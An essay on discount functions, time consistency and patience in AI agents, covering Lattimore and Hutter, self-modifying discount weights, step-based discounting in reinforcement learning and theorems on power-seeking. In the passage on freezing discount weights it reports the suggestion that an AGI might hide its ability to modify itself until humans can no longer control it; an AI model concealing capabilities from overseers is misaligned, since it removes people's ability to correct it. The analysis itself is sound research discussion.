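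Halevy also tested the properties on students. They chose between a payment of $10 or $100 and a different payment a week later. They made this choice both for the present and for a date four or five weeks away, then chose again when that date arrived. More than half were time-consistent, but only three quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a hyperbolic curve could not explain their changes of mind. One possible cause is that their need for cash had changed.

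Lattimore and Hutter state exactly which discount functions are time-consistent. They let the agent have a different list of weights at every age. If d(k, t) is the weight it puts at step k on a benefit at date t, the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

An agent's choices stay consistent over time only if its later weights are the original ones multiplied by a common number. This multiplication scales the value of every plan equally, so it changes no choices. If the ratio between two dates' weights changes, the agent will reverse its choice between some pair of rewards on those dates. For the hyperbolic agent above, the weight of year 11 relative to year 10 is 11/12 at the start and 1/2 in year 10. The agent therefore reverses its choice whenever the later reward is between 1.09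 and 2 times the earlier one.

The theorem allows any pattern of weights on calendar dates, as long as the agent keeps to it. If the weights depend only on delay, the exponential curve is the only consistent one. After one step, a benefit that was D + 1 steps away is D steps away, so the weight at delay D must be the same multiple of the weight at delay D + 1 for every D. Only an exponential curve has that property. Strotz had already proved this for continuous time.

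### Moving windows and fixed end dates

One simple way to limit an agent's planning is to make it care equally about everything within a fixed number of steps and not at all about anything later. If this window moves forward with the agent, the results can be terrible.

Suppose the owner of the wine whose quality after t years is t/(t + 1) cares only about this year and the next. In year 1 the quality is 1/2, so the owner plans to drink the wine in year 2, when it will be 2/3. But in year 2 the owner also considers year 3, when the quality will be 3/4, and waits again. Lattimore and Hutter use the same sequence of rewards to show that such an agent can delay for ever and receive nothing. Looking more years ahead does not help, because the wine is always best in the last year the owner considers.

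The following weights show why the moving window fails the test and a fixed end date passes.

| Rule and year of decision | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-year window, in year 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-year window, in year 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed end after year 3, in year 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed end after year 3, in year 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the moving window, the weight of year 3 rises from 0 to 1 while the weight of year 2 stays the same. Multiplying both weights by the same number can't produce that change. The weights on the remaining years never change if the end date is fixed, so the owner waits until year 3 and then drinks. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason, but somebody has to choose that lifetime in advance.

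Foresight helps the owner with the moving window, though it did not help the investor in the earlier example. Suppose the owner knows that he will drink the wine in any even-numbered year but not in an odd one. In year 1 he waits, because 2/3 is better than 1/2. In year 2 he drinks, because otherwise he would leave the bottle until year 4, which is outside his window. His self in any one year gains nothing by departing from this policy. But drinking only in odd-numbered years is equally stable and gives the owner only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights from the beginning.

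Programs that play board games often use a moving window, looking a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. They also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, do little harm. By its original standards, the agent loses at most about the sum of the changes in its weights from step to step. Over a long enough life, though, many small changes can add up to a large loss.

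### Would an artificial agent have this problem?

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would probably disagree with its later self. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options from best to worst and picks the one it ranks highest. An agent can do this at every moment and still disagree with its later self, just as two rational people can disagree with each other. Miller and Yampolskiy reason that most ways of discounting are time-inconsistent, meaning that they lead to this kind of disagreement, so a utility function that emerged unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent too. One copied from human preferences could inherit our inconsistencies. They urge programmers who can choose the utility function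 to choose a consistent one.

The "almost certainly" depends on how one counts. Most discount curves that depend on delay are inconsistent, but every fixed list of weights on calendar dates is consistent, and so is having no discounting. Designers also don't choose curves at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a constant discount factor keeps the total reward over an endless future finite and makes learning algorithms converge, so designers often treat it as a setting to tune. A system trained with a constant factor may not end up with goals that discount the same way, but the convention makes a random draw a poor model.

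In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) offer a different reason to expect inconsistency. They argue that a truly forward-looking agent cares about its overall well-being at every future date, not just its momentary satisfaction, and that this well-being includes how it will then feel about its own future. They show that such an agent is necessarily time-inconsistent. The argument does not apply to a paperclip maximiser that counts clips and does not care about its own well-being.

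Inconsistency can be expensive even if it is not irrational. Suppose the agent with k = 1 owns a right to 100 units in year 10. It would pay a small fee today to exchange this for 150 units in year 11, then pay another fee in year 10 to change back, so it would lose both fees and end up with the right it started with. An agent that foresaw this would refuse to pay the first fee unless the exchange were binding.

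### Freezing today's weights

Unlike people, an AI might be able to rewrite its own preferences. Agents usually have reason to protect their goals from change, but Omohundro allowed for exceptions where a change would improve how other agents behave. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an inconsistent agent's later selves are in some sense other agents.

Their example starts with the weight 1/(1 + t) on utility t periods away. The agent can make its later choices match its present wishes by changing this weight to

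1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the change. Each calendar date then keeps for ever the weight it had at the moment of modification, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. In the investment example, the modified agent reaches year 7 and compares 1,709/8 = 214 with 5,767/11 = 524, so it carries on to year 10.

The modification also makes the agent more patient over time. After m years, its discount rate for the coming year is about 1/(1 + m). The rate is 100 per cent at the start, 10 per cent after nine years and 1 per cent after 99. After 99 years, the modified agent would give up 100 units for anything over 101 a year later, whereas an unmodified one would still demand more than 200.

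Such an agent's discount rate eventually falls below any constant growth rate. If its factory grows by 10 per cent a year and has no final date, the agent therefore has no best time to stop building machines. The same problem arises if its resources grow only as t³ and it spends them all at once, because their value at the start, t³/(1 + t), also rises without limit. With a constant discount rate, there would be a best date to spend them.

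The sleeping civilisation is an even more extreme example. An exponential discounter has to be almost perfectly patient to accept the sleep. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 divides the supposed gain of 10³⁰ by only about 1.4 trillion, the length of the wait in years, so at the start it values the sleep nearly 10¹⁸ times as much as computing now. But without the modification, it would wake hundreds of billions of years early and lose almost all of the gain.

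Lattimore and Hutter also note that hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so even one clip a year has no finite total value. Squaring the weights makes the total finite. The discount rate is then twice as high at each time, but it still falls towards zero.

An agent that freezes its discount weights today permanently gives extra importance to the few years after today, while one that waits until year 10 gives it to the years just after year 10. Each self would prefer to freeze its own weights, so an agent that can make the change has reason to do it early.

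Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why it might not:

- Its makers may have prevented it from changing its goals.
- The agent may not want the change, for example because it dislikes altering its own goals.
- It may bind its later self in other ways, even by reducing that self's intelligence or information so that it defers to the old plan.
- It may hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer control it.
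- It may be in too much of a hurry to spend even a few nanoseconds on the change while galaxies drift out of reach.
- Relativity may leave it without a single measure of elapsed time.

The fifth reason seems very weak. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a delay of one nanosecond loses about 10⁻¹⁶ of a galaxy. An agent that expects to make decisions for billions of years should gain far more than that from making them consistently.

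An agent may also disagree with its later self because time passes more slowly for a fast-moving traveller or near a black hole. The later self could change its own discounting by choosing where to go. If the agent sends a copy of itself to another star at high speed, the copy will have aged less when it returns, and the two may disagree about what to do next. The agent could instead discount by a single clock chosen in advance, such as one at home, but it would then have to keep track of that clock wherever it went.

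### When the hazard is uncertain

A hyperbolic curve need not come from a preference about time at all. It can reflect the way people perceive long delays, or a risk of unknown size. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 how the second explanation works. An agent with no pure time preference weights later benefits by its chance of survival, which is e^(−λt) for a constant hazard rate λ. If it doesn't know λ, it should average this chance over the rates it thinks possible. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the calculation. When the probability density of λ is e^(−λ/k)/k, which has mean k, the average is exactly

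1/(1 + kt).

An example with two possible hazard rates shows why the curve flattens. Suppose a factory is equally likely to face a hazard of 1 per cent or 10 per cent a year. The expected hazard starts at 5.5 per cent. A factory with the higher hazard would probably not last 50 years. If this one does, the chance that it has the higher hazard falls to about 1 per cent, and the expected hazard falls to 1.1 per cent.

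Uncertainty about the hazard can reverse the decision about whether to acquire resources first. If the factory grows by 4 per cent a year and the agent knows that the hazard is 5.5 per cent, it should make paperclips at once. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 10 per cent, the agent should build machines first. The average hazard is the same, but growth exceeds the hazard if it is 1 per cent, and that case contributes most of the expected paperclips.

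The agent's curve is hyperbolic, but the agent does not reverse its plans. In the earlier choice between 100 units in year 10 and 150 in year 11, k = 1 now represents the expected hazard. At the start, the options are still worth 9.1 and 12.5. If the agent survives to year 10, its survival is evidence that the hazard is low. Its chance of lasting another year is now 11/12, so the 150 units are worth 137.5 and the agent waits for them. It would take the 100 units only if it ignored ten years of evidence and went back to its original estimate of the hazard, which would make the 150 units worth 75.

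An agent with frozen hyperbolic weights would also use the ratio 11/12, so learning from survival produces the same choices as Miller and Yampolskiy's modification without changing the agent's goals. In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) proves more generally that an agent with exponential pure time preference is time-consistent if it updates correctly on its survival, whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant.

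In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin also say that Sozou's model cannot explain reversals. In their example, someone plans in February to do seven hours of tax work on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, but puts it off when April arrives. They argue that the model predicts the person would be even more determined not to delay, because the expected hazard has fallen by then. I think this goes slightly too far. The person should be exactly as determined as before, because the choice matters only if the task still exists in April, so the February plan already allowed for the fall.

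Dasgupta and Maskin explain preference reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a more distant blackberry bush, which has better fruit but will probably ripen later. Either might ripen early, and at first this chance adds to the appeal of the blackberries. If days pass and nothing ripens, the chance of early fruit shrinks, and the blackberries lose more value because they are the better fruit. The bird may then be better off switching to the raspberries. Its preferences are still consistent, because it changes its mind in response to new information. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have turned this sensible response into an urge, which misleads animals and people when the timing of rewards is fixed.

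An agent can also be unsure which discount rate to use, rather than which hazard it faces. Averaging over several possible rates gives the same kind of flattening curve, but survival is no evidence about the right rate, so the agent does not update its weights as time passes. Halevy notes that this version does lead to inconsistent choices.

A similar difference appears in machine learning. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) builds on Sozou's account to train agents that estimate values over many horizons at once. Its hyperbolic agent does not take elapsed time as an input, so it restarts the discount curve at every step. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tests an agent that tracks elapsed time and adjusts its weights to stay consistent. Across 50 Atari video games, it scored 15.7 per cent better on average than an agent that also knew the time but kept the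 inconsistent weights, and the median gain was 8 per cent.

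## Whose clock counts

The delays so far have been in calendar years or steps of equal length. If the paperclip factory's owner thought a thousand times faster than a person and built machines for 990 calendar years before making its first clip, it would experience a wait of 990,000 years.

The paperclip maximiser has no reason to care how long it experiences a wait to be. Two histories of the world with the same clips on the same dates are equally good by its goal, even if it spends the wait thinking in one and switched off in the other. The experienced length of the wait can affect the choice only if the goal refers to it, as it would for an agent that wants to avoid being idle, or if it changes how many clips the agent ends up with.

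People often dislike waiting itself. George, Moll and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, give the example of a diner who can wait twenty minutes for a table at a favourite restaurant or sit down at once in a worse one. If the diner's inner clock runs fast, the twenty minutes may seem longer and more unpleasant. The diner may then choose the worse restaurant to avoid the wait, even if they value a good dinner just as much later as now.

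### A faster mind

A faster agent can do more while it waits. Design work that would take thirty years at human speed takes eleven days at a thousand times that speed, although steel cools and ships sail no faster. In the factory model, better designs would appear as a higher growth rate.

Suppose faster thinking raises growth from 10 to 12 per cent a year, and everything ends in 1,000 years. The agent should then stop building machines 8.3 years before the end instead of 10, and it makes about 400 million times as many clips. It therefore waits slightly longer by the calendar to start making clips, but more than a thousand times longer by its own clock.

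Thinking fast also takes energy, which the agent could put into machines. If it has nothing to decide for a century, it does better to run slowly or switch itself off. A perfectly patient agent would do this too, because it saves resources.

### Discounting by the step

Some agents have an objective in which time is measured in their own steps. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding what they do, the standard model advances one decision at a time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) explains that an action at one step affects the reward at the next, and that the model cannot represent an action that lasts for a variable time. The discount factor γ applies once per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one. Those 69 steps take 69 seconds for a system that decides once a second and nearly three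 days for one that decides once an hour.

An agent that takes n steps a year has a yearly discount rate of −n ln γ. The table applies this to a factory that grows by 10 per cent a year and has no final date, again with γ = 0.99.

| Steps | Yearly discount rate | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One a quarter | 4.0% | Keep building machines |
| One a month | 12.1% | Make paperclips at once |
| One a day | 367% | Make paperclips at once |
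| One a second | About 32 million % | Make paperclips at once |

Moving such an agent to faster hardware could turn it from a patient investor into one that never invests, with no change to γ. This applies only if the agent's goal is actually the discounted sum.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time, which counts steps, from physical time. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. With that γ, a robot that chooses ten actions a second looks ten seconds ahead. If its engineers raise the rate to fifty actions a second without changing γ, it looks only two seconds ahead.

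Adjusting the discount factor to the length of the step fixes this. Each new step is a fifth as long as the old one, so the new factor is 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998, and the robot again looks ten seconds ahead. Tallec and colleagues also scale the reward for each step by its length, since otherwise the faster robot would collect five times as much reward for each second of work.

The faster robot can still be hard to train even with correct discounting. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of taking each available action and acting as well as possible afterwards. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second makes little difference to the total, so small errors in the estimates can hide which action is best. Tallec and colleagues prove that the differences between the actions' values vanish as the step shrinks to zero. In their experiments, the performance of standard methods collapsed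 with short steps even when the discount factor was right. A version that learns these differences divided by the step length performed much better.

### Discounting by elapsed time

A semi-Markov model lets each action take its own length of time. *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020), which applies such models to emergency call centres, defines them as models in which the agent chooses an action, stays in its current state for a holding time, and then moves to the next state. A common choice is to multiply later costs by e^(−αt), where t is the holding time and α is a discount rate.

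In *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, Bradtke and Duff adapted the standard learning algorithms to discount in this way. If every action takes one unit of time, their model reduces to the ordinary one, with the same discount factor at every step.

The two rules can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent can repeat either a one-hour job that yields 10 units at the end or a ten-hour job that yields 50.

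| What the agent maximises | Short jobs only | Long jobs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total, with a factor of 0.99 per decision | 990 | 4,950 |
| Total, with a factor of 0.99 per hour | 990 | 473 |
| Average reward per decision | 10 | 50 |
| Average reward per hour | 10 | 5 |

An agent that discounts per decision chooses the long jobs and earns half as much per hour, because it treats ten hours as a single step. The last two rows show the same mistake without discounting. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) describes how semi-Markov models avoid it by dividing total reward by elapsed time instead of by the number of actions. An agent that maximises this average over an endless future is indifferent to any single finite wait, because even a century without reward leaves the long-run average unchanged.

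When decisions come at irregular times, engineers have to choose whether to discount for each short interval that passes between decisions or once per decision, however long the gap. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes both options for a system that controls lifts, and found little theory to guide the choice. Sutton and colleagues let agents choose long courses of action, such as going to lunch or travelling to a distant city. They discount for each small step within these actions, because discounting once per decision would treat a trip to another city as no longer than a muscle twitch.

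The holding times can also come from measurements. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) suggests this for computer models that track physical equipment, where an action such as recalibration takes a fixed time.

### An incentive to pause

According to *Why wait?* (2026), every decision about waiting involves a reward that typically grows with time and a discount function that falls. If an agent discounts by its own steps, the reward still grows with calendar time, but the discount function falls only when the agent takes a step. If the agent can stop taking steps, it can stop the discounting while the reward keeps growing.

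Suppose an agent takes one step a day, discounts by γ = 0.999 per step, and can have 100 units now or 200 in ten years. If it stays awake, the wait lasts about 3,650 steps and the 200 units are worth only about 5 to it now, so it takes the 100. If it sets a timer and switches itself off, the wait takes a single step and the 200 units keep almost all their value. Even if it woke once a month to check that nothing had gone wrong, the wait would take only 120 steps and the 200 units would be worth about 177.

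More generally, let ρ = −ln γ be the discount rate per step. An agent that takes n steps a year and keeps running while its resources grow at rate g for s years multiplies their present value by e^((g − nρ)s). If it pauses for the same period, it multiplies their present value by e^(gs).

The monthly agent in the earlier table discounts at 12.1 per cent a year and would not invest in a factory that grows by 10 per cent, but it would let the factory grow while it slept. Suppose that without supervision, growth falls to 6 per cent and there is a 3 per cent risk each year of losing the factory. The expected value of waiting still rises by 3 per cent a year, so the agent should build machines and sleep. It would take on a long project that it could sleep through, even though its discount factor suggests that it would never take on a long project.

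The incentive to run slowly continues after the factory starts making paperclips. If the factory runs without help and the agent counts clips made while it is asleep, each clip counts for more when the agent has taken fewer steps before it is made. So the agent should run as slowly as it safely can. How slowly depends on the harm that could happen between its steps, such as a fire or theft it could have prevented.

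The civilisation that sleeps until the universe cools would gain in the same way if it discounted only by the time it experienced. An agent that does not discount would gain only the energy it saved by pausing. Discounting by elapsed time also removes the incentive, since ten years asleep then count as ten years.

This incentive follows from the formula, but a trained system might never discover it. In the standard model, the world advances only when the agent takes a step, so the agent cannot sleep while its resources grow.

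An agent that changes its speed could easily look inconsistent to an observer who goes by the calendar. It might refuse a one-year wait on Monday, learn how to switch itself off, and accept a ten-year wait on Tuesday. *Time, Self, and Intertemporal Choice* describes a similar idea about people from Debajyoti Ray and Peter Bossaerts, who suppose that people discount by an internal "biological time" that varies randomly relative to calendar time. Someone whose choices are consistent by this internal clock can look inconsistent to others.

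The LessWrong post *continuallyadjusted discounted preferences* introduces the strange behaviour of discounting agents by asking readers how likely they think time travel is. Time travel matters to an agent that discounts by calendar date if its curve e^(−rt) continues into the past, where the weights rise above 1. At 5 per cent a year, a clip made a thousand years ago counts for as much as 5 × 10²¹ clips made today, so the agent would prefer one chance in 10²⁰ of sending a single clip back a thousand years to having 50 clips now. A designer could prevent this by giving past dates no more weight than the present.

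### Interest on a starship

Clocks can also disagree for physical reasons. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, asks how merchants should charge interest on goods that travel at close to the speed of light. He wrote the paper in 1978 and called it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". The difficulty is that a voyage takes less time by the ship's clock than by clocks on the planets. The ship's time is the planetary time multiplied by

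√(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.8 of light speed, the multiplier is 0.6.

Suppose a merchant takes goods to a planet four light-years away, exchanges them for local goods and returns at once. The round trip takes 10 years on the planets and 6 on the ship. The ship and cargo cost 100 credits, and the interest rate is 5 per cent a year. If interest accrues by the planets' clocks, the merchant must sell the foreign goods for at least 100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163 credits to justify the voyage. If it accrues by the ship's clock, 100 × 1.05⁶ ≈ 134 credits is enough. If the goods sell for 150, the voyage is worthwhile by the ship's clock but not by the planets' clocks.

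Krugman settles this by considering opportunity cost. Merchants charge interest because they could have bought a bond at home instead. The bond is worth 163 credits when the ship returns, whatever the ship's clock shows, so a merchant who sells the goods for 150 is 13 credits worse off than one who bought the bond. Krugman therefore concludes, in his First Fundamental Theorem of Interstellar Trade, that interest on goods in transit follows the planets' clocks. He assumes that the two planets are at rest relative to each other, so that their clocks agree.

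A merchant who emigrates with the cargo never comes back to collect on a bond. Krugman replies that the emigrant could buy a bond before leaving and sell it on arrival to somebody travelling the other way. The buyer will pay for all the interest the bond will have earned by the end of the return journey. Krugman shows that in a competitive market where interest is the only cost of transport, the emigrant gets the same from selling the bond as from selling a cargo. This requires trade in both directions, but nobody has to make a round trip. His second theorem is that competition makes interest rates equal on the two planets.

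The same reasoning applies to an agent that thinks fast but owns a slow factory. It can make paperclips today or let the factory grow instead, and the factory grows by the same amount each year however quickly the agent thinks.

Travellers may still discount their own pleasures by the years they live through. A merchant who leaves 100 credits in bonds and spends the ten years on the ship comes home to 163 credits after ageing six years, a return of 8.5 per cent per year lived. Someone who wants 7 per cent for each year of waiting would buy the bond if they travelled but not if they stayed at home. At 0.99 of light speed, the return is 41 per cent per year lived. A fast ship therefore shortens the wait for an agent that discounts by its own clock, much as switching itself off would.

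The ship's clock also determines how quickly the cargo ages. Scientific American's *Krugman's Theory of Interstellar Trade* remarks that a merchant could keep roses fresh on the way to Alpha Centauri, but the first customers might be dead by the time the roses arrived. A cargo that loses 3 per cent of its value for each year it ages would lose 17 per cent on the merchant's voyage, compared with 26 per cent over the same ten years in a warehouse. A paperclip maximiser that counts clip-years would also have to choose between the two clocks, because a clip that makes the voyage exists for six years by the ship's clock and ten by the planets'.

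### How long a delay feels

People's choices about delayed rewards may depend on how long each delay feels. *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting* (Kim and Zauberman, 2009) describes a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, in which people wanted an extra $15 to wait three months for a $15 lottery prize and an extra $45 to wait a year. The first answer implies a discount rate of 277 per cent a year, and the second 139 per cent. But if a year feels only twice as long as three months, both answers imply the same rate when delay is measured in felt time, because the prize has to double for each stretch that feels as long as three months.

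Takahashi (2005), in *Loss of self-control in intertemporal choice may be attributable to logarithmic time-perception*, derived the general curve. According to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of its stimulus, as with loudness. Suppose that this also holds for time, so that a delay D feels as long as

τ = a ln(1 + bD),

where a and b are constants. Someone who discounts at a steady rate k over felt time values a benefit of size A at Ae^(−kτ). Putting in the expression for τ gives

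V = Ae^(−ka ln(1 + bD)) = A/(1 + bD)^(ka).

When ka = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbolic curve. With b = 1 per year, the value falls to a half after one year, a quarter after three and an eighth after seven. Each halving takes the same amount of felt time, but the first takes one calendar year, the second two and the third four. Someone who discounts this way applies a constant rate to felt time, but their preferences can still reverse as a reward approaches. Takahashi offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

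Kim and Zauberman tested a similar idea on 66 students. The students stretched a line on a screen to show how long each of twelve periods felt, from three months to three years. They then said how much they would have to receive to postpone a $75 gift certificate by each period. The felt length of t months was about 1.05 × t^0.72, so three years felt about six times as long as three months instead of twelve.

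| Delay | Discount rate by the calendar | Discount rate by felt time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 119% | 75% |
| 12 months | 63% | 59% |
| 36 months | 41% | 53% |

If the students had discounted at a constant rate over perceived time, this curve implies that their rate over calendar time would have halved between delays of three months and three years. It actually fell by about two thirds, so time perception could explain much of the fall but not all of it.

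The estimate also depends on how researchers ask. *Hyperbolic Discounting*, a paper on the choices of substance abusers, reports an earlier experiment in which people marked how long delays felt on a fixed 180-millimetre line. They put three months at 106 millimetres and three years at 140, which would make three years feel only a third longer than three months. Kim and Zauberman used a line that could grow without limit because they suspected that a fixed one makes people mark long delays too close together.

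Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019), in *Looking ahead*, tested 178 people using real money and delays from one day to one year. In calendar time, the estimated yearly discount rate fell from 111 per cent for a one-day delay to 56 per cent for a one-year delay. In felt time, it was 23 per cent for one day and between 12 and 15 per cent for every delay from a week to a year, with no statistically significant difference among these longer delays. People were still more impatient when they could have the money today. This resembles quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies a single penalty to everything that is not immediate.

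It is less clear that impatient people have faster inner clocks. In Kim and Zauberman's experiment, features of students' time perception correlated only at about 0.3 with how hyperbolic their choices were. George and colleagues tested the link with 226 people, who pressed a key when they thought a given interval had passed and then chose between small rewards after one second and larger ones after 2 to 16 seconds. Neither the speed nor the precision of their inner clocks predicted their patience, and any true correlation is probably below 0.24. Patience in this task did not predict patience in a survey about hypothetical rewards.

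The result counts against a general link between a fast clock and impatience, but it does not refute a theory about how people imagine months and years, because these intervals lasted seconds. However, *Parahippocampal–ventromedial prefrontal cortex functional coupling mediates the association between subjective time perception* (Han and Jung, 2025) reports a link in a brain-scanning experiment where the direction of a moving scene changed how fast time seemed to pass.

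Waiting can also produce a hyperbolic curve with no distortion of time at all. An animal that waits for one reward often cannot look for another. Suppose it earns 1 unit of food a minute elsewhere and, about every 15 minutes, finds a chance to get 10 units by waiting for 5. The wait costs it 5 units of other food. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* calls this the opportunity cost and adds an apportionment cost, which arises because accepting such chances changes how the animal divides its time. Here that is another 1.25 units, so the chance is worth 3.75. In general, an animal that only wants the most food per minute values a reward r after a delay t at

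(r − at)/(1 + t/T),

where a is what it earns elsewhere per minute and T is the time it spends elsewhere between chances. The denominator has the hyperbolic form, although the animal has no preference for early food.

*A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) derives a curve of the same shape for an animal that looks back over a limited stretch of its past to judge how well it is doing. The animal is more patient when this stretch is longer. Unlike the animal, a paperclip maximiser that can leave one machine waiting and run a million others does not give up other rewards by waiting for one.

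An artificial agent with an accurate clock doesn't need to perceive long delays as shorter than they are. But if it learned its goals from human choices, it might copy the falling discount rates in those choices. Its designers would then have to decide whether people's choices or their constant discount rate over perceived time better expresses what they want.

An agent's sense of duration might also depend on how much an experience changes its memory, rather than on calendar time or the number of steps it takes. Ortega and Tishby (2016) propose this measure in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*. In their simulations of artificial agents, discounting could be exponential or hyperbolic, depending on the kind of model the agent used to predict its future.

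### When the wait itself matters

The agent's own time counts directly if its goal concerns its own experience. An agent that wants as many pleasant hours as possible gets a thousand times as many per calendar year if it runs a thousand times faster. If waiting is unpleasant, running faster also makes every wait worse. Suppose each subjective year of boredom lowers an agent's utility by 1 unit, and a reward of 5,000 units is ten calendar years away. At human speed, the agent loses 10 units to boredom and should wait. At a thousand times human speed, it loses 10,000 units, so it should not wait unless it can slow down, sleep or find something to do.

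Boredom may also grow as the wait goes on. *A sojourn-based approach to semi-Markov Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to handle rewards that depend on the time an agent has already spent in its current state, and suggests that such rewards could represent human biases. The best action then also depends on how long the agent has been waiting, so two agents with identical factories and prospects could rightly choose differently because one had been waiting longer.

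A long wait can matter even to an agent that cares only about paperclips if its goal might change in the meantime. Suppose an agent has a 0.01 per cent chance each subjective year of permanently losing interest in paperclips. At human speed, it has about a 9 per cent chance of losing interest during the 990 years of building machines. At a thousand times human speed, it is almost certain to lose interest. Judged by its present goal, the faster agent faces a hazard of 10 per cent per calendar year, which cancels the factory's 10 per cent growth. If it has no final date to plan around, it no longer gains anything by waiting.

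The agent could reduce this hazard by running slowly, by sleeping, or by leaving the factory to simpler machines that cannot change their goals. Sleep helps only if the drift comes from the agent's own thinking. If it comes from slow damage to the hardware that stores the goal, the damage builds up with calendar time, and a sleeping agent cannot repair it.

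## Theorems on patience and power

Most of the agents discussed so far have had a known goal, usually making paperclips. Nobody can check every other goal one by one, so several researchers have tried to prove general results about whether patience would make agents favour gathering resources under most other goals.

### A crossroads with three exits

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) work with Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Turner and colleagues fix the states and actions but leave the reward function open to compare what an agent would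 do under many different goals.

In their example, the agent stands at a crossroads with three exits and cannot return once it leaves. One exit leads to a dead end, where the agent stays for ever. The left exit leads to a room with two corners. The agent can move back and forth between them, but it can stay in only one. The right exit leads to a similar room where the agent can stay in either corner.

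The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, it takes the best discounted total the agent could get from there under each possible reward function, and averages the results:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into a weighted average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

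Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. In the right room, it can move to the better corner and stay there. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so either corner has a power of 2/3.

Now put the agent in the left room, in the corner where it can stay. At the next step it can have the better of the two corners, worth 2/3 on average. But if that is the other corner, it has to come straight back. Two steps from now it will therefore be in its original corner in either case, which is worth 1/2 on average. The average rewards run 2/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and discounting them gives a power of

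(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| Discount factor | Dead end | Left room | Right room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| Close to 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The two rooms give equal power at γ = 0, because an agent that cares only about the next step has two choices in either room. Their power diverges as γ rises, because having to leave the better corner starts to matter.

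Patience also changes which exit the agent is likely to take. When γ is close to 0, only the first state beyond each exit matters, so each exit is best for a third of the possible goals. When γ is close to 1, the right room is best for 47 per cent of goals, the left room for 29 per cent and the dead end for 24 per cent.

### Results that need patience and results that don't

The paper's theorems do not assume that rewards are independent or uniformly random. For any assignment of rewards to states, the right exit is better than the left in at least as many shuffles of those rewards as the left is better than the right. This is because the right room offers a copy of everything the left room does, so if a shuffle makes the left exit better, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right exit better. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour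 an action.

This result holds for every γ from 0 to 1. It suggests, for example, that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, however impatient it is, since breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options.

But the larger set of options must contain an exact copy of the smaller one, step for step. Gathering resources usually breaks this condition, because the additional options arrive later. Suppose an agent can settle in one place now, or walk L steps down a corridor without reward to reach a hall with nine places and settle in the best of them. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, the best place in the hall is worth 0.9 on average, and walking is the better choice for a share 0.9γ^L of goals.

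| Discount factor | Longest walk that most goals favour |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 11 steps |
| 0.99 | 58 steps |
| 0.999 | 587 steps |

With γ = 0.99, even a hall with unlimited places would extend the longest walk only to 68 steps, because no place can be worth more than 1. The paperclip factory can justify much longer waits because its output keeps multiplying. Most of the reward functions in this model have no such pattern, because a state with a thousand machines is as likely to get a low reward as a state with one.

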